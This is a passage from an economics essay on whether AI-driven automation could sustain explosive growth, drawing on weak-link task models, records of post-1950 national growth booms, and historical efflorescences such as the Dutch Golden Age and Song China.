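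In research, too, if AI takes over only a fixed share of tasks, the tasks left to humans soon limit discovery. In Aghion and colleagues' model, if ideas get harder to find, output ends up higher but growth returns to its old rate. Growth stays higher for as long as AI keeps taking over more tasks. Output reaches infinity at a finite date only if AI does every research task, though a large enough share would be sufficient if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one.

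### What unlimited free software would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for what happens if machines become infinitely good at one set of tasks and nothing else changes. Here s is the share of total costs that those tasks account for, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

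Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. With an elasticity of one half, the exponent is 1, and unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Jones also uses this example in talks. The last column of the table applies the formula to all work that people could do remotely on a computer, assuming this work makes up a third of output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work |
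|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The result depends heavily on the elasticity, so the evidence for a low value is important. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between machines and workers lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and these are probably too high for this purpose because they include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines. Computers provide a more direct check. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen as its price collapsed. The share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent.

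Jones's later figures are even more pessimistic. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation from the published version of his essay in which output rises by 19 percent when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

The software example, though, covers only the tasks that software does today. An AI system that also does the work of accountants and engineers belongs in the right-hand column, and one that can run a robot would affect an even larger share of the economy.

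### Seventy years of automation

To find out how automation has affected growth so far, Jones and Tonetti split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = general improvement + machines' share of income × machines' lead

General improvement covers people getting better at their tasks and anything that raises output across the board. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, in percentage points a year.

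No data existed on how quickly tasks had passed from people to machines, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

When machines take over a task, the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output even if none of them gets better at any task. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks has the same effect as making every worker 1.43 percent more productive, so automating 1.7 percent a year accounts for about 2.4 points of growth. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by only 2.3 percent a year, so workers' general improvement must have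 been about zero or slightly negative. Total factor productivity still grew by 1.2 percent a year. Machines earned 35 percent of income, so they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti examined separately, the lead ranged from 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in computers. They treat these numbers as minimums because they assume firms tend to automate the tasks where human labour is most expensive.

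They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth, because the tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that further progress on them hardly mattered. When a firm switches from a worker to a machine, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine doing the task quickly improves.

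Much of this rests on ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half as high, the machines' lead in American business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it turns negative. Jones and Tonetti also revised the lead between drafts, from at least 5 points in every sector in January 2026 to at least 3 in March. It is hard to doubt that machines improve faster than people, but how much faster remains quite uncertain.

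### Two paths to 2060

Jones and Tonetti use these results to project growth. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output funds more research. Ideas become harder to find, with a β of 3, and people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year. In the slow scenario, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business as a whole. In the fast scenario, the gap is 9.5 points because machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry.

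| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, March 2026 version | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person, March 2026 version | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060 if machines can do every task |
| Newer figures, May 2026 | 15% above the old trend in 2060 | Growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040 |

The newer figures come from slides that Jones presented in May. In the fast scenario, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", income per person doubles a little more than twice between 2020 and 2040. In the slow scenario, the acceleration adds about a fifth of a doubling over forty years.

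Growth explodes in this model, as in the linked-technology model, if the combined strength of the feedback is above 1. It is about 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. Even in the fast scenario, with feedback at twice the threshold, income takes about forty years to reach infinity, because the tasks that still need humans slow growth until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

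In the slow scenario, long-run growth depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth falls towards half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth rises slowly towards 19 percent a year. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so an economist watching only the growth rate during that time would see it rise but could not tell whether the rise would continue.

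The fast scenario begins in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, but American output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. The scenario is therefore more useful as a count of years from whenever machines in general begin to improve like computers than as a forecast for particular dates. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect something in between.

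### Growth spurts inside AI research

Cunningham and colleagues apply the weak-link argument to AI research itself. They think AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that this will tend to produce growth spurts. In their example, training depends on two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiency of each process, overall efficiency A follows from

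1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI helps improve only the second process. When A1 = A2 = 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. A tenfold gain in the second process raises it to 0.91, and unlimited gains raise it only to 1, so the spurt can at most double overall efficiency.

The feedback weakens long before that limit. At the start, a 1 percent gain in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. After the tenfold gain, another 1 percent gain raises it by only 0.09 percent and so does much less to make the next AI system a better researcher.

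Acceleration could last longer if AI improves the part that uses most of the computing. Suppose the process AI can improve initially uses 100 units of computing, and the one it cannot improve uses 1. Each 1 percent gain in the improvable process raises the size of its next yearly gain by 0.5 percent, and each 1 percent gain in overall efficiency raises it by another 0.8 percent through more capable AI. With these invented numbers, overall efficiency grows at an accelerating rate until the improvable process uses 5 units, still five times as much as the other. Total use has then fallen from 101 units to 6, which is about four doublings of efficiency. Another two and a half doublings are possible, but growth slows throughout them.

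Cunningham and colleagues note that a spurt can also end because the improving process nears its own limit. If a process accounts for half of all costs and its efficiency can double only once more, that doubling raises overall efficiency by a third.

They expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. If AI later becomes good at the neglected part, another spurt can follow. A spurt may also accelerate AI software without accelerating the economy. This could happen if AI became excellent at the narrow skills that speed up AI research while a shortage of suitable data held back its other skills.

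Weak links are therefore compatible with either a short or a long acceleration. If AI speeds up only some of the necessary tasks, growth accelerates for perhaps one to four doublings of whatever AI is improving, which could take months in software, where research moves quickly. If machines gradually take over the remaining tasks as well, growth can keep rising slowly for decades, and output may double only once or twice before the change is obvious.

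### Where the freed workers go

Automation frees workers for the tasks that machines cannot do, as in the hypothetical laboratory with 100 tasks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applies this to the whole economy. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it needs more workers. He expects people will probably have worked out how to automate the last task by then.

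Binder's reply accepts that every task is necessary. Even the strictest weak-link model, in which tasks combine in fixed proportions, allows twenty-fold growth. Binder changes the assumption about labour. Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the remaining work fixed, so the people whose jobs AI has taken in effect produce nothing. In their example of free cognitive work, half the workforce becomes available. If those people moved to the other tasks and did them equally well, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19 percent. If firms also doubled the machinery in use on the remaining tasks, output would rise about 2.4-fold.

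Binder's point weakens the projections for 2060 much less, because workers in Jones and Tonetti's full model already move to the tasks that machines have not taken over. Growth in that model is slow because machines take over the remaining tasks slowly.

His figure also depends on what "one task in 20" means. If the last task took 5 percent of working hours at the start, moving everybody to it allows 20-fold growth. If it took 25 percent, growth stops at fourfold, or two doublings. Former accountants would also have to be able to do the last task, which is more plausible for warehouse work than for surgery. Many of the hardest cases don't affect Binder's forecast, because it covers physical output rather than GDP. Factories can multiply without automated doctors or babysitters, so those jobs don't limit industrial growth, even if they limit how much better off people feel.

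### How fast the remaining tasks can fall

Other critics dispute the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fast scenario. It forecasts that robots will be able to do general human labour by about 2030. Weak links such as energy would remain after that, but most would no longer be human, so the slow improvement of people would no longer limit growth.

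People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's count. For that to fall to 1 percent by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly twenty times the historical rate. Bayesian Investor expects such a speedup because AI systems now carry over what they learn from one task to another, which earlier machines could not do, and argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, show little of this change. The evidence is strong for work on a computer, where the length of the tasks AI can complete has been rising very quickly. The case for extending this to physical work is weaker. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia through the night and rewiring a renovated building, and fast progress on software benchmarks is little evidence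 that AI will soon do either.

The model also treats new ideas as a single stock that improves machines at every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks because those are the most profitable to solve. This would change which tasks improve, and so how quickly the human share shrinks. The objection is reasonable, but high prices attract inventors only if they have some idea how to solve the problem. Nursing and child care have been expensive for a long time, and this has not yet produced machines that can do them.

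Coey's other suggestions would change the feedback itself. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves anything else. AI might also help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, and a stock of digital workers that grows with investment would ease the shortage of human workers. Coey admits that listing such extensions is far easier than building a model with them. Until someone builds one, it is hard to know how much each extension would shorten the forty years of the fast scenario.

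More certainty about when powerful AI will arrive might not settle the argument. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. Bayesian Investor, unusually, attributes nearly all of the dispute with Jones to disagreement about when capable robots will arrive.

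## How long fast-growing countries have kept it up since 1950

Economists can't yet test these models on an economy transformed by AI, but they can study the shorter bursts of fast growth since 1950 in the national accounts of well over a hundred countries. By some counts these booms usually fade within a decade, while by others many last a generation. Much of the difference comes from the rules economists use to decide when a boom starts and ends.

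### Four ways to count booms

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, looked for eight-year periods in which income per person grew by at least 3.5 percent a year and at least 2 percentage points faster than before. Income also had to end above its earlier peak, which excluded countries that were only recovering from a slump. In 110 countries they found 83 such accelerations starting between 1957 and 1992. A typical country had about a one in four chance of starting one in a given decade. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, enough to leave income almost 40 percent higher after eight years than it would have been otherwise.

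This rule shows whether a boom reached eight years, but not how long it lasted. Hausmann and his co-authors could follow 69 of the accelerations for most of another decade. Growth stayed above 2 percent a year, roughly the long-run average of rich countries, in 37 of them. It was between zero and 2 percent in 16 and negative in the other 16.

Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2008), in *What Makes Growth Sustained?*, measured the length of growth spells directly, using a statistical test to find years when a country's average growth rate changed. A spell begins when the rate rises to at least 2 percent a year per person and ends when it falls below that. Requiring at least five years between changes, they found 103 spells in 140 countries. Their regional averages imply that the 48 finished spells lasted about 11 years on average. The other 55 were still running when the data ended in the mid-2000s,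 and had already lasted an average of 20 years.

Very fast growth seems to last a much shorter time. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, listed 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, long enough for income per person to almost double. In the episodes that followed, median growth was 2.1 percent a year, close to the world average.

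In its 2008 *Growth Report*, the Commission on Growth and Development, a group of policymakers and scholars, studied 13 economies that had grown by at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more. D+C's *Promoting progress* lists Botswana, Brazil and China among them. The commission measured growth in total output, so population growth helped countries qualify. Brazil qualified, but its income per person grew by only 5.2 percent a year between 1967 and 1980, and then hardly at all for 22 years.

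| Study | Rule | Booms | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausmann and colleagues | Income per person grows at least 3.5% a year for eight years, 2 points faster than before | 83 | At least 8 years by definition |
| Berg and colleagues | Income per person grows at least 2% a year between two breaks | 103 | About 11 years if finished, 20 so far if not |
| Pritchett and Summers | Income per person grows more than 6% a year between two breaks | 28 | Median of 9 years |
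| *Growth Report* | Total output grows at least 7% a year | 13 | At least 25 years by definition |

### How the rule shapes the answer

Suppose that 10 percent of the booms still running end each year. Half of all booms would then end within about 6.6 years, and about 7 percent would last at least 25 years. The same process can therefore produce both short booms and generation-long ones, even if the countries with long booms did nothing special.

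An economist who counts only booms of at least eight years would miss 57 percent of the booms in this example, and the median length of those counted would be 14.6 years, more than twice the true median. The choice of window also affects counts in real data. When Hausmann and colleagues shortened theirs to five years, the number of accelerations rose from 83 to 125, and when they lengthened it to ten years, the number fell to 37.

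The median of nine years for very fast growth also depends heavily on Pritchett and Summers's rule that breaks must be at least eight years apart. Of their 28 episodes, 17 lasted eight or nine years, and some of these were probably shorter booms that the method stretched to the minimum. The method also splits a long boom in two if growth speeds up partway through. South Korea's boom from 1962 to 1991 appears as episodes of 20 and 9 years, and China's from 1977 to 2010 as episodes of 14 and 19 years. Werker (2012), in a study of countries whose total output grew by at least 10 percent a year, joined neighbouring episodes and so counted China's boom as one episode of 33 years.

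Counting the two Korean episodes as one boom, and the two Chinese episodes as another, leaves 26 booms, of which ten lasted more than nine years. Those ten continued for a combined 89 years past their ninth year, during which seven of them ended, a rate of about 8 percent a year. At that rate, half of the booms that pass nine years would last at least another eight. Ten booms are too few for a precise estimate, but a boom seems more likely to continue once it has outlasted the typical one.

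Economists who leave out unfinished growth spells underestimate how long spells last, because the longest ones are the most likely to be still running. The usual solution is to estimate the risk that a spell ends in a given year, using all the years in which one could have ended. The 103 spells that Berg and his co-authors found lasted a combined 1,600 years or so. Roughly 1,100 of those years came after a spell's first five, when the method allows it to end. With 48 endings, the risk is a little over 4 percent a year, which gives a median length of about 20 years, nearly twice the average for the finished spells alone.

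So the two sides of the dispute are largely describing different rates of growth. Growth per person above 2 percent a year has commonly lasted about two decades. Growth above 6 percent has usually lasted about one decade, and only South Korea, Taiwan and China kept it up for a generation.

### Regression to the mean and other predictors

Fast growth is itself the best predictor of a slowdown. Countries that grow unusually fast in one decade tend to be much closer to average in the next, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Pritchett and Summers found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.36 between countries' growth rates in one decade and the next. With two decades in between, the correlation was 0.15 or less. A country growing 5 percentage points faster than average in one decade would typically grow about 1.5 points faster than average in the next. Pritchett and Summers gave this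 tendency as the main reason growth in China and India would slow.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain why booms end. The same pattern would appear whether countries had bad luck, adopted bad policies or ran out of things to copy, and it doesn't predict when a particular boom will end.

Some economists have looked for a level of income at which growth tends to slow. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2011), in *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down*, put it at around $17,000 per person in 2005 prices, which they expected China to reach by 2015 or soon after. They counted a slowdown when a country with an income above $10,000 per person averaged growth of at least 3.5 percent a year over seven years, then at least 2 points less over the next seven. With revised data, the same economists found that slowdowns clustered at two income levels instead, near $11,000 and $15,000 (*Growth Slowdowns Redux*,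 2013). The average drop in growth was 3.6 points.

The lower cluster appeared partly because the revised data moved South Korea's main slowdown from 1997, when its income was $17,843, to 1989, when it was $10,570. A threshold that moves this much when the data are revised is a weak guide to when the next country will slow. Pritchett and Summers also found that a country's income mattered far less than its growth rate. They estimated that a country with average growth and China's 2011 income had a 4.5 percent chance of being near a slowdown in a given year. Raising its income to $20,000 increased the chance to 5.7 percent, while giving it China's growth rate increased it to 14.4 percent.

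Economists expect some slowdown as a country gets richer. *Growth Slowdowns and the Middle-Income Trap* (Aiyar, Duval and colleagues, 2013) therefore counts only large, sudden and lasting drops below the path that a country's circumstances would predict. It does not count a gradual slowdown as a country approaches the leading economies.

Outside shocks and domestic conditions also affect how long growth spells last. Berg and colleagues estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in American interest rates increases the risk that a spell ends in the next year by 25 to 50 percent. Spells also lasted longer in countries with more equal incomes, more democratic institutions and freer trade. Each additional point on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100, raised the yearly risk by 4 to 14 percent. But some of these results rest on very few cases, and one of the inequality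 estimates is based on only 13 spell endings.

Hausmann and colleagues found that economic reform and moves towards democracy made lasting accelerations more likely, though only 16 percent of lasting accelerations came with or soon after economic liberalization, and only 9 percent of economic liberalizations led to one. High export prices and financial liberalization tended to precede accelerations that faded. In a replication titled *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, Xu (2011) found the results fragile when he changed the sample or the measures.

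Regression to the mean can easily make a move to democracy look like the cause of a slowdown. Pritchett and Summers list 22 large moves to democracy in countries that had been growing faster than average. Growth slowed after 21 of them, by a median of 3 percentage points. These countries had typically been growing by 5 percent a year, so regression to the mean alone would have slowed them by about 2 points.

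### What ran out

Several sources of catch-up growth can be used only once, including surplus farm labour. Suppose half of a country's workers farm and produce 1 unit each, while the other half work in factories and produce 4 each. Average output per worker is 2.5. Moving all but 5 percent of workers into factories raises it to 3.85, about 0.6 of a doubling, and leaves almost nobody else to move.

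Investment can also rise only so far. A country that raises investment from 15 to 35 percent of output adds machines and buildings much faster for a time, but it cannot repeat that increase. And each additional machine raises output by less if the number of workers stays the same.

Soviet planners moved millions of people off the land and put a growing share of output into machines and factories. Output grew by about 5 to 6 percent a year in the 1950s, and in 1961 Paul Samuelson wrote in his economics textbook that the country had a substantial chance of overtaking the United States by the 1980s. By the early 1980s, growth had slowed to about 2 percent a year.

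William Easterly and Stanley Fischer compared the Soviet Union with market economies in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995). Capital had also grown much faster than output in Japan and South Korea, so rapid capital growth alone could not explain the Soviet slowdown. Easterly and Fischer concluded that the Soviet economy differed in having an unusually low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which made extra machines a poor replacement for scarce workers.

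A low elasticity greatly reduces the gains from adding capital. If capital earns a third of income and the elasticity is 0.4, doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by 18 percent. A second doubling adds only 7 percent, and a third doubling adds less than 3 percent. With an elasticity of one, each doubling would add 26 percent.

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan got much further before slowing. The table uses the growth rates from Pritchett and Summers and joins back-to-back episodes.

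| Economy | Growth above 6% per person | Years | Doublings of income per person | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 11 | 1.4 | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–1991 | 29 | 2.8 | 4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 32 | 3.0 | 3.5% |
| China | 1977–2010 | 33 | 3.8 | Still running in 2010 |

Nearly half of Japan's workers were in farming, forestry and fishing in 1950, but fewer than a fifth were by 1970. In South Korea, farming's share of employment fell from 63 percent in 1963 to about 18 percent in 1990, while investment rose to nearly two fifths of output. Both countries also had fewer foreign methods left to copy. Japan's income per person was about two thirds of the American level when its very fast growth ended in 1970, and about four fifths by 1990. Japan then stagnated, with income per person rising only 12 percent in 20 years.

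Running out of methods to copy cannot fully explain these slowdowns, because South Korea slowed when its income was about two fifths of the American level, and China slowed when it was poorer still. In China, farming's share of employment has fallen from 70 percent in 1978 to less than a quarter, and the working-age population has stopped growing. Investment peaked at more than 45 percent of output around 2011. Much of it went into housing, and the property crisis that followed still holds down consumer spending. China has used up much of its surplus labour and its room to invest more, but it still has a lot to learn from richer economies.

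### Inputs or efficiency

In the 1990s, economists disputed whether most of East Asia's growth came from additional workers, education and capital. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young used growth accounting to separate these contributions from efficiency gains. He found that efficiency in Singapore rose by only about 0.2 percent a year between 1966 and 1990, while output grew by more than 8 percent a year. In Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, efficiency rose by roughly 2 percent a year, which was good but not extraordinary.

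Paul Krugman compared Asia's growth with the Soviet Union's in his 1994 essay *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, which relied on Young's earlier results. In Singapore, the share of the population with jobs had risen from 27 to 51 percent, and investment from 11 to more than 40 percent of output. Neither increase could be repeated, so Krugman expected growth to slow.

In 2002, Chang-Tai Hsieh challenged the figures for Singapore. If the country had built up capital as fast as its national accounts implied, with almost no gain in efficiency, the return on that capital should have fallen sharply, but market returns showed no such fall. Using wages and returns instead of the national accounts, he estimated that efficiency had grown by about 2 percent a year. For South Korea, his result was close to Young's.

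Growth accounting also understates how much better methods contribute to growth. Better methods make investment more profitable, so firms add capital. Growth accounting attributes about a third of the eventual gain to that capital, even though firms would not have added it without the better methods.

Evidence from the start of booms also suggests that inputs alone don't explain them. Jones and Olken, in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, found that investment plays a negligible part when growth accelerates, although it falls when growth collapses. Hausmann and his co-authors found that the investment share rose by about 16 percent around the start of an acceleration, which would take it from 20 to about 23 percent of output, for example. If it takes 3 units of capital to produce an extra unit of yearly output, that increase adds only about 1 percentage point to growth, while the average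 acceleration was 4.7 points.

Hsieh's figures change the explanation of Singapore's growth more than they change the forecast of a slowdown. Even if efficiency rose by 2 percent a year, most of the growth came from adding workers and capital, and much of that increase could not be repeated. The slowdown was far milder than the Soviet one. Singapore's income per person grew by 7.9 percent a year from 1968 to 1980 and then by 4.2 percent a year for three decades.

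### The 2014 warning about China and India

Pritchett and Summers used regression to the mean to predict how fast China and India would grow after 2013. Many forecasters at the time expected both booms to continue. Official figures are now available to check the first decade of the predictions.

| Growth per person, 2013–2023 | If 2000–2010 growth had continued | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
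| China | 9.7% | 5.0% | About 5.6% |
| India | 6.0% | 4.2% | About 4.9% |

The predictions were a little too low in both cases, but closer than simple extrapolation, especially for China. The pandemic reduced actual growth, so the predictions might have been further off without it. Forecasters who used knowledge of the two countries did better over shorter periods. In October 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected Chinese income per person to grow by 6.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2018, and the official figure was about 6.4 percent.

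Pritchett and Summers predicted growth of 3.3 percent a year in China and 3.9 percent in India for the decade after 2023. Both countries are well ahead of this so far. China's total output grew by about 5 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and the IMF expects 4.5 percent in 2026 (The New Indian Express, *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%*, 2026). Growth per person is a little higher because the population is shrinking slightly. The IMF forecasts 7.0 percent for India (IANS, *IMF raises India's growth forecast to 7 pc*, 2026), or about 6 percent per person. The IMF expects world output to grow by 3.1 percent (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026), so neither country has yet regressed to the mean.

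Pritchett and Summers also warned that China's boom could end abruptly, as booms often do. They thought the country's authoritarian politics and its officials' wide discretion over businesses made this more likely. Growth has instead slowed gradually, falling by about half since 2010. By official figures, which some economists consider too high, growth per person stayed above 6 percent a year until about 2018. That would make the boom 41 years long, with output per person doubling about four and a half times.

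The length of India's boom depends on the growth threshold used to define it. Growth per person averaged more than 6 percent a year only from 2002 to about 2010. With a threshold of 4 percent, the boom began in 1993 and is still going.

### Catch-up booms as a guide to AI

These booms were mostly catch-up growth, so they are weak evidence about how long AI-driven growth could last. A leading economy would probably grow more slowly than East Asia did unless AI also sped up invention, but no gap to a richer country would limit how far it could grow.

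Fast-growing countries ran out of farm workers to move into factories, but companies could manufacture more AI systems and robots to do the work. Krugman's argument that growth from adding inputs must fade depends on an economy being unable to produce labour. It would apply to AI only if people still had to do some of the essential work.

The limit on investment would remain if machines could do all the work, but it would matter less. No country can invest more than its whole output, and few have invested more than two fifths. With a fixed workforce, growth slows once the investment share stops rising, whereas a fully automated economy could grow steadily with a constant share. If such an economy invested 40 percent of its output and needed 3 units of capital for each extra unit of yearly output, it would grow by about 13 percent a year, before allowing for wear and tear.

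That would be faster than any of the 28 episodes of very fast growth, none of which reached 10 percent a year per person. The countries involved could buy proven technology and hire foreign engineers, and some had governments determined to industrialize almost regardless of the consequences. Their record is therefore useful evidence of how fast people can build factories, train workers and reorganize firms when they already know what to build. For an economy to grow much faster, AI would have to take over much of that work as well as the research.

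The record also gives reason to expect interruptions. Higher interest rates, financial crises and political upheaval have cut booms short in countries that still had plenty to copy, and an AI boom that depended on heavy borrowing or a few suppliers could be just as vulnerable. But the samples contain almost no direct evidence about growth at the frontier. Of the 83 accelerations that Hausmann and his co-authors found, only one was in the world's leading economy, the United States, where growth per person rose from 0.9 to 3.9 percent a year in an acceleration that began in 1961.

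## What ended earlier periods of growth in the world's leading economies

Economies that led the world before industrialization are better evidence about frontier growth than the post-war booms, because they had few richer neighbours to copy. Many of them grew for a time. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, the sociologist Jack Goldstone (2002) used "efflorescence" to mean a period when population, living standards, cities and technology all advanced together. His cases include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China, none of which led to an industrial society.

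Historians disagree about whether such growth runs out by itself or whether something outside cuts it short. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, argues that it runs out because a cluster of improvements spreads through the economy within a few decades, no others of similar size follow, and population growth then stops incomes from rising. Eric Jones, in *Growth Recurring* (1988), argued that tendencies to grow existed everywhere but that political greed usually suppressed them. Goldstone treats Jones's idea as an earlier and less precise version of his own, but only Jones's implies that many of these economies could have kept growing under better rulers.

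### The Dutch Republic

Holland, the richest Dutch province, has the best records. From the fifteenth century, its people built better ships, drained land, and used more wind power and peat, a fuel they dug from bogs. These advances reinforced one another. Cheap shipping brought grain from the Baltic, so farmers could specialize in dairy products. Windmills sawed timber for more ships, and merchants invested their profits in draining more land.

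Income per person rose by about 56 percent between the 1540s and the 1590s, or almost 0.9 percent a year, while the population grew by 37 percent. Total output kept growing until the 1640s, quadrupling in a century, and then hardly changed for 160 years. In the first years of the nineteenth century, income per person was only 4 percent higher than in the 1590s.

Van Zanden and Bolt, in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* (2021), reject this reading. They accuse Goldstone of choosing the peaks and troughs of a very noisy series, in which income per person appears to jump by 24 percent in the single year 1547. When they fit a trend to every year from 1348 to 1807, they get steady growth of about 0.2 percent a year. They find similar rates before 1572, between 1573 and 1648, and afterwards. But 1572 falls in the middle of Goldstone's fast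 half-century, so this test is poorly suited to finding the spurt because it splits it between two long periods. Even if van Zanden and Bolt are right, income per person would have taken about 350 years to double at that rate.

Population pressure may explain why incomes stopped rising in the 1590s, but it cannot explain why growth failed to return. Holland's population fell by about a tenth between the 1670s and the 1750s, yet income per person was still below its old peak. Foreign competition came late. The first Navigation Act, which shut Dutch ships out of much of England's trade, dates from 1651, about sixty years after incomes levelled off. War, tariffs and rivals who copied Dutch techniques probably deepened the later decline.

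Goldstone's explanation fits the timing better. Services grew from 48 to 65 percent of Dutch output between the 1540s and the 1560s, and their share was slightly lower two centuries later. Productivity growth between 1720 and 1800 was an eighth of its rate between 1540 and 1620. The Dutch had made a large shift into trade and shipping that they could not repeat.

### Classical Greece

Greek growth was slower but lasted much longer. The classicist Josiah Ober (2022), in *Economic Development in Antiquity*, estimates that consumption per person roughly doubled between 800 and 300 BCE, which is about 0.15 percent growth a year. The population of the Greek city-states grew at least tenfold over the same period, so total consumption would have doubled more than four times. Much of the increase came from territorial expansion, as Greeks founded new cities around the Mediterranean and the Black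 Sea.

Ober calls the data "radically incomplete". He has to infer consumption from evidence such as the size of houses, the number of walled cities and the wages of Athenian labourers. Those wages bought 13 to 16 litres of wheat a day, about four times what a worker needed to survive.

In his view, new technology played a fairly small part. About a thousand self-governing cities competed with one another and copied whatever worked, including coinage, commercial courts and standard harbour taxes of about 2 percent. Trade became cheaper and safer, so cities could specialize. Dry regions imported wheat and sold wine, olive oil and manufactured goods. As trade grew, each city had a stronger reason to keep its rules attractive to merchants.

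Ober doubts that the Greeks had run out of food or land by 300 BCE, because grain from Cyrene in North Africa made up for local crop failures. He blames the loss of self-government, which was partial under the Macedonian kings and much greater under Rome, when the cities were taxed to pay for Rome's armies and capital. This supports Jones's view, but archaeologists see signs of decline in mainland Greece as early as the third century BCE, before Roman rule and while many cities still ran their own affairs. Greeks were then leaving for Egypt and western Asia as soldiers, officials and colonists, which may explain part of the early decline. Roman taxation better explains why growth did not resume than why the decline began.

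### Song China

Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China had the highest living standards in the world, according to Broadberry, Guan and Li's *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*. Farmers planted faster-ripening rice, which fed larger cities. Canals connected those cities, and merchants used paper money to trade between them. Printers sold farming manuals, and coal-burning ironworks supplied tools. The population roughly doubled to about 100 million.

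Whether incomes rose is much less clear. Broadberry and his co-authors find that income per person fluctuated at a high level without a lasting upward trend. Edwards (2013), in *Economic Revolution*, argues that Song China did begin an economic revolution, but that growth per person was slow because the revolution was not based on science. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, estimate that the efficiency with which China used its land, labour and capital improved under the Northern Song and mostly declined under the Ming and Qing. During the Northern Song, the region around the capital, Kaifeng, was more than twice as rich as Britain.

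These estimates could easily miss a boom in new industries. Van Zanden and Bolt point out that about three quarters of the Chinese GDP series moves with grain output and that the weights stay the same from 980 to 1850. Iron's weight is about half a percent, so a sixfold rise in iron output would raise measured GDP by only about 2.5 percent.

Invasion is the obvious explanation for the end of the Song boom. The Jurchen captured Kaifeng in 1127 and took the north, including its ironworks, and the Mongols conquered the rest by 1279. In 1973 the historian Mark Elvin argued that China did not industrialize later because labour had become so cheap, and materials so scarce, that labour-saving machines were no longer profitable. The Ming dynasty's bans on private overseas trade, which others blame, began in 1371, far too late to have ended the boom. If the income figures are right, there was no long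 rise in living standards for the Jurchen invasion to end.

### The early Abbasid caliphate

The Abbasid caliphs founded Baghdad in 762, and the region prospered for roughly the next two centuries. Farmers adopted cotton, sugar cane and other crops from further east, and growing cities gave them a market for these crops. Papermaking spread, and merchants could trade across a huge area in a common language.

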